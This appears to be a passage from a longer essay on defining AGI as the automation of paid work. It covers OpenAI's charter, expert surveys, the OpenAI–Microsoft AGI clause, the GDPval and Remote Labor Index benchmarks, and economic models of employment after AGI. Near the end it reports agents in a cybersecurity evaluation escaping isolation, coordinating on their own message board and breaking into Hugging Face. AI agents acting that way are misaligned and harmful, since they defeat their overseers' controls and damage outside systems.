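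If work is weighted by current wages, a system could meet the charter's definition and later fail it just because it made the work cheaper. Suppose machines take over work that earned 60% of all wages, and competition then cuts the price of that work by nine-tenths. If the amount of work stays the same, the machines' share of the total value of all work falls from 60 out of 100 to 6 out of 46, or 13%.

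### A seventy-year gap between two questions

People who forecast when machines will be able to do all human work face the same choices, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests that the wording can change their answers by decades. The survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), used two descriptions of a world in which machines outperform people at everything.

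One description is "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports on an earlier survey in the series, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is "full automation of labor", which arrives when unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

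The combined forecast gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116. It gave machines the same chance of doing every task better than humans by the mid-2040s, about 70 years earlier.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations are made of tasks. So full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Even if a job is more than its tasks, because somebody has to notice what needs doing and take responsibility for the result, noticing what needs doing sounds like another task, and it is hard to believe machines would need 70 years longer to learn it than all the others.

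The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before the 774 respondents gave a date for full automation, Grace and colleagues asked them about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. The phrase "every task" may instead make people think of things that computers already do. To separate the effect of the order from that of the wording, a survey would have to ask about full automation both with and without the earlier questions.

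An earlier survey found a similar gap. "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. They expected full automation much later than high-level machine intelligence, and gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

The dates themselves deserve less trust. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The respondents also hadn't seen a model beat the ARC-AGI puzzles or solve open problems in mathematics.

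Another survey, from 2019, left fewer choices open. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that it defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks are those in O\*NET, an American database of what people do in each occupation. This definition is much clearer than the charter's, and our imaginary machine would fail it as a paralegal by 2.5 percentage points if we weighted its tasks by the hours they take. But "collectively" means that a thousand special-purpose machines could meet the definition together, which Nilsson had hoped to avoid.

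| Definition | What it counts | How much | Standard | Must it be cheaper? | Year of the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs | A fraction | Acceptable | Not stated | Not fixed |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Most | Better than humans | Not stated | Not fixed |
| 2019 survey | Tasks | More than 90% | Better than the median paid worker | Not stated | 2019 |
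| High-level machine intelligence | Tasks | All | Better than human workers | Yes | Not fixed |
| Full automation of labor | Occupations | All | Better than human workers | Yes | Not fixed |

Two people who both define AGI by jobs may be using definitions from different rows of this table, so they could give different dates for AGI even if they agree about how fast AI is improving.

### The AGI clause

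For several years, a commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

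The Microsoft contract gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The charter would have done little to settle the argument, because its wording allowed OpenAI's lawyers to compare a system with average workers on desk tasks and Microsoft's to compare it with experts in every occupation.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more specific definition in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That amount was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors.

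Profit is a very poor test of intelligence. Apple makes roughly $100 billion in profit a year, largely by selling phones, so earning that much is not sufficient for general intelligence. It isn't necessary either. If five companies built equally capable AGIs and competed on price, they might all make little profit, and an AGI that its developers gave away would make none. Profit would also depend on patents, taxes and the price of electricity, which have nothing to do with how well a system thinks.

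The contract's threshold for AGI makes much more sense as a way to protect investors than as a definition of intelligence. Microsoft had put money into OpenAI in return for a capped share of future profits, and it risked losing its rights before it had collected that share. Under the reported terms, OpenAI couldn't end those rights until it had systems that could earn enough to pay the early investors in full, even if it announced a scientific breakthrough before then.

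Even so, the condition was less exact than the dollar figure suggests. It required systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, not profits that OpenAI had already made. To judge that ability, someone would have had to forecast sales and costs over many years, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposite incentives in making the forecast.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, including the right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

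The panel removed the most obvious problem, since OpenAI could no longer judge a question on which its own income depended. But it didn't settle what "AGI" means. The experts might agree completely about what a system could do and still disagree about whether "most" work included roofing. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. If the reported profit threshold was still part of that definition, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting at least as much as in AI.

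By then Amazon, a rival of Microsoft, had complicated Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action.

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* states that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that Microsoft will stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft both conclude from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone. They are almost certainly right,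 because the licence and the payments now end on fixed dates whatever OpenAI builds.

| Period | What decided whether OpenAI had AGI | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | No test in the public announcement | Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| From 2023, as reported in 2024 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | The same rights, but only once early investors could be paid in full |
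| From October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, verified by a panel | Exclusivity, and research rights that would otherwise last through 2030 |
| From April 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

No panel ever ruled on a claim of AGI under the clause, so we don't know how well it would have worked. The two companies replaced it with dates and percentages, which are much easier to enforce. Their reason wasn't that they had agreed on what AGI means.

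OpenAI seems to be relying less on the term AGI. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less concerned with a future AGI than the charter was. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to update its positions as it learns more. When Willison checked the charter that month, its definition of AGI still had the same wording as in March 2019.

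A company can still benefit from claiming to have built AGI, because the claim may attract customers, investors and staff. But OpenAI can no longer use such a claim to take back what it licensed to Microsoft. When Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, none of the terms that OpenAI and Microsoft had published depended on whether he was right.

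## Testing AI on paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work but doesn't specify how to measure it. In the autumn of 2025, two benchmarks of paid work appeared within about a month of each other, and their results seemed to conflict. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model did at least as well as a human expert 47.6% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with Scale AI, the best system completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard.

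### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They were chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, by taking the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. GDPval may therefore leave out up to 40% of the work in an occupation, such as a paralegal's trips to court.

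Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a possible client. The worker gets a price list, has to look up the World Health Organization standards that the quote must follow, and should produce a spreadsheet. An average task takes an expert about seven hours.

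Another expert in the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and ranking two or more answers, without being told which came from a person. Each comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. The experts could sometimes guess which answers came from a machine, for example because Grok's answers occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

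A win means that the expert grader preferred the model's work to the human's, and a tie means that the grader thought them equally good. OpenAI's headline figure adds wins and ties together, so a model exactly as good as the human experts would score above 50% if there were any ties. For example, if a fifth of the comparisons were ties, it would win 40%, lose 40% and score 60%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, so it was still somewhat worse than the experts.

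But many of the losses were narrow. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost. In 23% of these ratings the new expert preferred the model's work, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for mistakes such as insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis.

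The share of GDPval comparisons in which experts prefer the model's work or call it a tie has risen quickly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties.

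In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results for a variant called GDPval-AA instead. Brand and Burnham explain that in the version they examined, an AI judge compares models with each other and the human work is left out, so the ratings can rank models but can't show that any of them is better than an expert.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, didn't ask anyone to invent tasks. They bought most of their projects from people on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and paid an average of $41 for a sample of past work. They started with 550 projects and kept 240. Each one consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. Brand and Burnham describe three of the ten public examples:

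- making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features
- arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments
- producing pictures of several possible interiors for an apartment, from its floor plans and photographs

The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, and the average price was $633. A few large projects raise both averages. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

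Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. Each judges whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. A majority vote determines whether the project passes, and the share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is mainly because they rejected nearly every project. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time, so the figure gives little reason to think that evaluators would pick out the same few successes. The evaluators also spent only about 11 minutes on each judgement, which is not long for checking work that took days.

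The errors they found at first were usually obvious, though. Agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, and drew houses that changed shape from one view to the next. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. The agents did better at making sound effects, designing logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

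The best system in October 2025 was an agent called Manus, which scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. As with Nilsson's test and the charter, the result depends on whether we count pieces of work or add up their value.

The first scores were probably too low. According to Brand and Burnham, agents had only an hour for each project, and their computers lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gave agents up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. In this set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%.

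The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, that result covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is partly due to the better harness, but we can't tell how much of it. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run. Still, going from 6 projects to about 38 in nine months is a large increase, and the newer models probably account for much of it.

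### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both scores are for the same model, so the gap must come from the tests and how people ran them.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that experts wrote | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Number | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
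| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| What counts as success | An expert finds it as good as the human work, or better | It satisfies the brief as well as the human work, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Project length probably doesn't explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks, even though the freelance projects take people about four times as long. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, where success stayed level or rose slightly with the time a person needed. Models finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would have taken a person hours, yet they failed at jobs that are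 quick for a professional, such as transcribing a piece of music.

A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, supports this. It comes from the company Mercor and tests work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that takes people only about two hours. In February 2026 the best model scored 30% on it, compared with 74% on GDPval. Mercor's experts had revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the two scores aren't cleanly comparable, but they still show that short tasks can be hard for models.

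The type of file seems to matter more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators could judge in a web browser. This ruled out work such as back-end programming, whose results are hard to see, and left a lot of design, video and audio. Models are worse at producing these, and also at checking them. A model can reread its own report, but to check a 3D design for holes, it has to open the right program and rotate the object.

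In one project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It delivered a crude model and a good-looking picture from an image generator that didn't match the model. A client who looked only at the picture might have been satisfied with the work.

The need to deliver every part of a project makes this problem worse. The median public GDPval task requires a single file, but a freelance project often requires several that fit together, and a client may reject all of them if one is missing or broken. The earbuds project requires a 3D model and five animations, so an agent that produced only four animations would fail even if those four were excellent.

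Both benchmarks give the model all the context it needs, so the amount of context doesn't explain the gap. Having this context makes both easier than most office work, where finding out what the boss wants can take a long time. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less context by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

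The Remote Labor Index's standard of acceptance isn't obviously stricter than GDPval's. Work slightly worse than the human's can pass on the Remote Labor Index if it meets the brief and a client would accept it, but it would lose on GDPval. However, a GDPval answer only has to match or beat one person's work, so it could win despite a serious fault if that person's answer was even worse. A client is less likely to accept work with a serious fault, much as the maintainers of a software project may reject code that passes every automatic test.

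GPT-5.5 was very good at self-contained office documents and poor at complete multimedia projects, so its scores on the two benchmarks don't really conflict. Neither score is an estimate of how much remote work it could do, because neither benchmark is a random sample of remote work. Both also leave out work that involves talking to clients or colleagues, which is most of what some remote workers do.

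### Why good work on tasks may not add up to a job

A small failure rate on each task can become a large one over a whole project. Suppose a project has $n$ steps, all of them have to go right, and each goes right with probability $p$ regardless of what happens in the others. The chance of completing the project is then

$$P(\text{complete}) = p^n$$

A worker who is 95% reliable at each step completes about 36% of 20-step projects ($0.95^{20}$). At 99% reliability, the worker completes about 82%. Completing 90% would require about 99.5% reliability at each step.

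A GDPval task takes an expert about a working day. If GPT-5.5 loses 15.1% of its comparisons with experts, and the losses are independent, it has a 44% chance of losing none in a five-task week ($0.849^5$). A loss often means only that the expert did slightly better. Catastrophic mistakes matter more. If they make up 3% of GPT-5.5's losses, as they did of GPT-5's, it makes one about every 220 tasks, or roughly one a year at a task a day. We can't say whether that is unusual without knowing how often human experts make such mistakes, and Patwardhan and colleagues had only the model's work rated this way.

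The formula assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose a system either understands a project and gets all 20 steps right, or misunderstands it and gets them all wrong. If it understands 95% of projects, it is still 95% reliable at each step, but it completes 95% of projects instead of 36%. Real projects are presumably somewhere in between. If failures were independent and longer projects had more steps, success on the Remote Labor Index should fall as projects get longer. Since it doesn't, we shouldn't use the formula to predict how AI will do on real projects.

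Checking also changes the calculation, because a mistake does less harm if someone notices it in time. If a check catches a share $c$ of the mistakes, and a second attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the reliability of each step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,r$$

Suppose the system gets each step right 95% of the time on its first attempt, and the check catches 80% of its mistakes. If second attempts also succeed 95% of the time, each step becomes 98.8% reliable, and the system completes about 79% of 20-step projects. But a system that failed because it can't do something will usually fail again. If only 30% of second attempts succeed, it completes 46% of the projects.

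Checks have to be accurate as well as frequent. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents overrated their own work, and that adding the critic improved results. But when the Center built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.3%. The humans had therefore rejected at least about 65% of the projects the judge approved. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, but it had the same trouble with professional software as the agents, so it would often have missed the same mistakes.

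A human checker is more reliable but costs more. On GDPval's public tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, or in about four and a half minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues imagined an expert who asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. With GPT-5's success rate of 39%, the expected time in minutes is

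$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360$$

This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. The less capable GPT-4o slowed the expert down, because its work was so often useless that most of the time spent reviewing it was wasted.

If we use GPT-5.5's 84.9% and keep the other numbers the same, the expert works about 2.3 times as fast. A model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes. Any further speedup would require people to trust the model enough to check its work less. This is probably why Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores on these benchmarks to change jobs without replacing them. People would spend less time doing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results.

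### Work that nobody announced

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use tasks fixed in advance. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its projects private, so a model can't simply learn the answers, but developers know what kind of work to expect and can train for it.

Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, a variant of Turing's game, is meant to prevent this. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) gives the candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, a computer with an internet connection, a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work without telling the candidate beforehand what it will be. For example, the candidate might train as a call centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. An AI system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

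Developers don't know in advance which job the judge will choose in Ng's test, so it is harder for them to tune their models to the test, deliberately or not. They can't prepare just for call-centre work if the judge might choose bookkeeping instead. The test also includes much of what GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out, since the candidate has to learn the job, deal with people, and remember what the supervisor said two days earlier.

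A single pass on Ng's test would show only that the system could do one job. A system that could do four out of five remote jobs would have an 80% chance of passing a test on one chosen at random. To find the jobs it couldn't do, judges would need to run many tests, each of which takes days and needs skilled people for comparison. Ng doesn't specify how many passes would be enough. Different judges would also set work of different difficulty, so two systems tested separately would be hard to compare. The test is better suited to checking a claim of AGI than to measuring gradual progress.

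A failure would be more informative, because Ng defines AGI as a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and such a machine should be able to learn to answer the phones. Ng says it would be good if every system failed, since this would reduce the hype about AGI.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a less ambitious test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI held them to the standards it expects of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In February, one of Epoch AI's researchers had tried to automate his own job, and AI had failed all of his tasks.

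The 65% is the share of marking criteria the models met, not the share of tasks they finished. An editor would still have to send back an article that missed a third of the requirements. Asked whether AI could do its staff's jobs, Epoch AI answered "not yet". We can't infer much about other workplaces from eleven tasks at one research organisation, but these tasks are closer to a job than GDPval's because the models have to find the information they need themselves.

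### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published scores on several benchmarks of computer work. Agents' Last Exam covers long professional tasks in 55 fields, and OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI lists AutomationBench among its tests of professional work.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
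| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |

The AutomationBench score more than doubled from Astra's predecessor to Astra, which came out about two months later. Astra still earned no more than half of the available marks.

Agents' Last Exam also shows how much a score can depend on whether unfinished work earns credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for 122 public tasks, gives Astra a score of 73.1% but a pass rate of only 42.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate in the leaderboard's ranking of leading models, at 45.9%. An employer handing over whole tasks would care more about the pass rate.

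EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI's announcement did not include GDPval. Astra would probably have done well on it, since GPT-5.5 had already reached 84.9%. But OpenAI built GDPval to compare models directly with paid experts, while its tables of Astra's work scores compare Astra only with other models. The tables therefore don't show whether Astra outperforms humans, which is the charter's criterion.

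## Does replacing workers show intelligence, and would intelligence replace workers?

If a future model beat the experts on every GDPval task and finished every project in the Remote Labor Index, and employers began using it instead of people, it might well count as AGI under OpenAI's charter. But that would not settle whether it was intelligent in any other sense, or whether an intelligent system would have to replace workers.

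### What jobs have that benchmarks lack

Benchmark writers have to think of every problem in advance, but nobody can foresee every problem that will come up at work. A hotel receptionist might have to deal with a burst pipe at midnight and then with a guest who has lost his passport, and no developer could have trained a machine on that exact sequence of events. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out most of these unforeseen problems because they give the model a finished set of instructions and files.

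Employers also have good reason to judge workers strictly, because an employer who overrates a worker loses money every month, whereas a company that advertises a benchmark score gains if the score is too high. Nearly everyone has a stake in whether a machine can do their job, while few people outside AI research care whether it can solve puzzles with coloured grids.

In *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI*, the technology writer Daniel Miessler (2026) separates "Soft AGI", a product that imitates general learning well enough to replace knowledge workers, from "Hard AGI", which actually learns as generally as a person. He finds Hard AGI fascinating but uses "AGI" to mean Soft AGI, because he cares more about humans than about computer science.

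That choice makes sense for someone who wants to know what will happen to workers, but it gives us no reason to think the system replacing them is intelligent. The two kinds may also be harder to separate than he suggests. He expects products that go through a new employee's orientation, take instructions from a manager and work with the team. A system that did this at one firm after another would have to learn each firm's habits, and it is hard to say what such "imitation" learning would lack. Block's machine could imitate a new employee too, but only in situations its programmers had foreseen.

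### Tractors and the work of 1800

ARC Prize calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because developers can build skill at particular tasks into a system without making it better at learning. A collection of machines as narrow as Deep Blue, which could only play chess, might do every job that exists today and still be unable to learn a new one.

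Tractors and combine harvesters now do most of the farm work that people did in 1800. Measured against the jobs of that year, machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work, yet nobody thinks a combine harvester is intelligent.

Replacing most workers is not sufficient for intelligence, even when the machines run by themselves. A defender of the charter could object that it requires "highly autonomous" systems, whereas a tractor needs a driver. But the automatic telephone exchange ran without anyone at the controls, and it was no more intelligent than the tractor, even though it replaced operators who had listened to each caller and decided which wires to connect.

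Defining AGI as replacing human workers is easier to defend if the system must also take over new jobs as they appear. When farm work disappeared, people learned to be typists and mechanics, but tractors could not do those jobs. A single system that took over today's jobs and then the new ones, without engineers redesigning it each time, would have to learn as those people did.

To see how much this matters, imagine a fixed collection of narrow machines that can do every present job, in an economy where 3% of jobs give way to new kinds each year. After twenty years the machines could do only

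$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$$

of the jobs. Engineers could keep the figure at 100% by building more machines, but then the engineers would still be at work, so the machines would not have replaced everyone. This saves the strictest definitions, which require machines to do every occupation, including the design of new machines. It doesn't save the charter, because "most" work leaves plenty of room for engineers.

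With these additions, the job definition is close to Chollet's, but the two still differ over how much experience a system may use. A new employee can often learn a routine by watching a colleague for a week. An AI system might need recordings of thousands of people doing the same thing. If recordings are cheap, the system could replace all of those people and still learn much less efficiently than any of them.

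Employers are already trying to collect such recordings. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) describes how Meta installed software on employees' computers in April 2026 to record keystrokes, mouse movements and screens as training data for AI. Many employees believed they were training their own replacements. More than 1,600 signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June the company had scaled it back.

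### Capable machines that nobody hires

The Meta episode also shows why a capable system might not replace workers. Gans and Landry point out that workers can obstruct the training while still doing their jobs, for example by dealing with customers on channels that the software doesn't record. Even when a system has learned the job, the law may require a licensed person to sign prescriptions, or an insurer may refuse to cover the machine's mistakes.

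Customers may also prefer to be served by people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed an economy in which people keep paying one another for personal services, such as coffee from a human barista, while machines produce most other things. Customers might still choose the barista even if a machine made better coffee.

"Levels of AGI", a paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, not on whether it is deployed. A system that can do the required tasks qualifies even if nobody uses it. If the definition required deployment, a new law could change whether a system counts as AGI without changing what the system can do.

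The principle seems right, but accepting it means giving up much of what made jobs attractive as a test. If nobody has hired the system, no employer has judged its work, and it hasn't had to handle emergencies such as a burst pipe. Somebody has to estimate how well it would do, and the obvious way is to give it sample tasks, which brings back the problems of GDPval. A long trial in a real workplace is a reasonable compromise, because it needs only one willing employer and doesn't depend on whether the rest of the economy adopts the system.

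### Jobs after AGI

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, goes further and describes an economy in which machines can do all work and people still have jobs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, starts from an equation for how much of each kind of work gets done:

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of this kind of work that people do, $Q$ is the computing power the economy devotes to it, and $\alpha$ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. For work that no computer can do, $\alpha$ is infinite. In Restrepo's model, the economy has AGI once $\alpha$ is finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which he assumes computers can do by controlling machines.

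Restrepo cites estimates that the economy's computers can perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second and that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$. If an AGI needed as much computing power as a brain, all those computers together could run between 1,000 and 100,000 copies of it, which is fewer than the number of workers in many cities. The estimate of the computers' total power dates from 2023 and capacity has grown a lot since, but an AGI could still exist for some time before there were enough chips to replace most workers.

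He treats the "human touch" the same way. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, is available at any hour and knows its patient perfectly, and he doubts that many patients would insist on a human. If such a system needed vast amounts of computing power, $\alpha$ for therapy would be very high, and human therapists would stay in business because they were cheaper.

Restrepo then assumes that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. He calls this "bottleneck" work, and calls the rest, such as fine dining, "accessory" work. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and may leave some accessory work entirely to people. Workers remain useful because every hour they work frees some computing for other things. If replacing an hour of someone's work would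 take 50 units of computing, and each unit could earn $0.60 elsewhere, that person's work is worth $30 an hour.

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

where $Q$ is now all the computing power in the economy, $H$ is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and $A$ is the output from one unit of computing. Labour's share of income is then $H/(Q+H)$. If computing and people contribute equally at first, workers get half of all income. When there is a hundred times as much computing, they get about 1%, although their wages haven't changed. An official who looked only at employment would see nothing unusual, while almost all income would be going to the owners of computers.

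This is a counterexample to the idea that AGI must end employment, but it depends on wages falling until everyone is worth hiring. People with something better to do than work for a very low wage would leave the workforce.

### When firms of machines compete with firms of people

A more recent model by Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, all of Google DeepMind, allows for this. Their paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), argues that tests of a single AI system miss what matters for the economy, because firms compete with one another and a firm can be much better than any of its members. It separates competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, the ability to work with others.

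The main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and the writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores for the two tasks, so a coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. The coordinators score 1 at both tasks and would rank last on any test of individuals, but they make everyone else more productive.

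Coordination determines how large a firm can get before misunderstandings and meetings cost more than another worker adds. If $c$ is the average coordination score of a firm's members, its most productive size in the example is

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

The coders and writers score 0.75, so they do best in firms of six. The best size would be 16 or 17 members at a score of 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm is always more productive. If AI scored above 1, one giant AI firm would take over any market big enough to buy everything it made.

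Imas and colleagues use "minimal AGI" for AI that at least matches the average person, tested alone, on both competence and coordination, but doesn't beat the best people at everything. In the example, all fourteen people keep their jobs when the AI only just reaches this average, because teams of people with different skills still do better than copies of one average all-rounder. But the AI's extra output lowers the price of what people make, so wages fall by 30% for the coders and writers and by 46% for the coordinators.

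The coders and writers even keep their jobs when AI has just become better than everyone at everything, though the coordinators don't. This result relies on people being willing to work for a quarter of what it costs to run one copy of the AI. When Imas and colleagues raise that minimum to the full cost of a copy, two things can happen:

- If AI gets better at the tasks, firms that combine people with AI replace their coders and writers gradually.
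- If AI gets better at coordination, firms of people survive until AI-only firms can undercut them, and then all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

The AI that causes the sudden loss scores 4 at each task, less than half of what a specialist scores, and it coordinates worse than the human coordinators. This mediocre AI puts every specialist out of work, while a superhuman AI in another version of this economy leaves them all employed, because the two versions differ in how little people will accept.

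Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and admit that their formula for output is "a little 'ad hoc'". The exact numbers therefore mean little, but the example is enough to show that neither capability nor job losses imply the other.

Their evidence that current AI coordinates badly is mixed. They cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and an interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. They also cite an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation set up their own message board, and 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure of control, but the agents don't seem to have coordinated badly.

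### Is there a milestone that ends work?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that "there is no milestone that companies might achieve in the lab" that would suddenly put everyone out of work. He co-wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which treats AI as being on the scale of the industrial revolution, but as a technology that will affect the economy much as earlier ones did.

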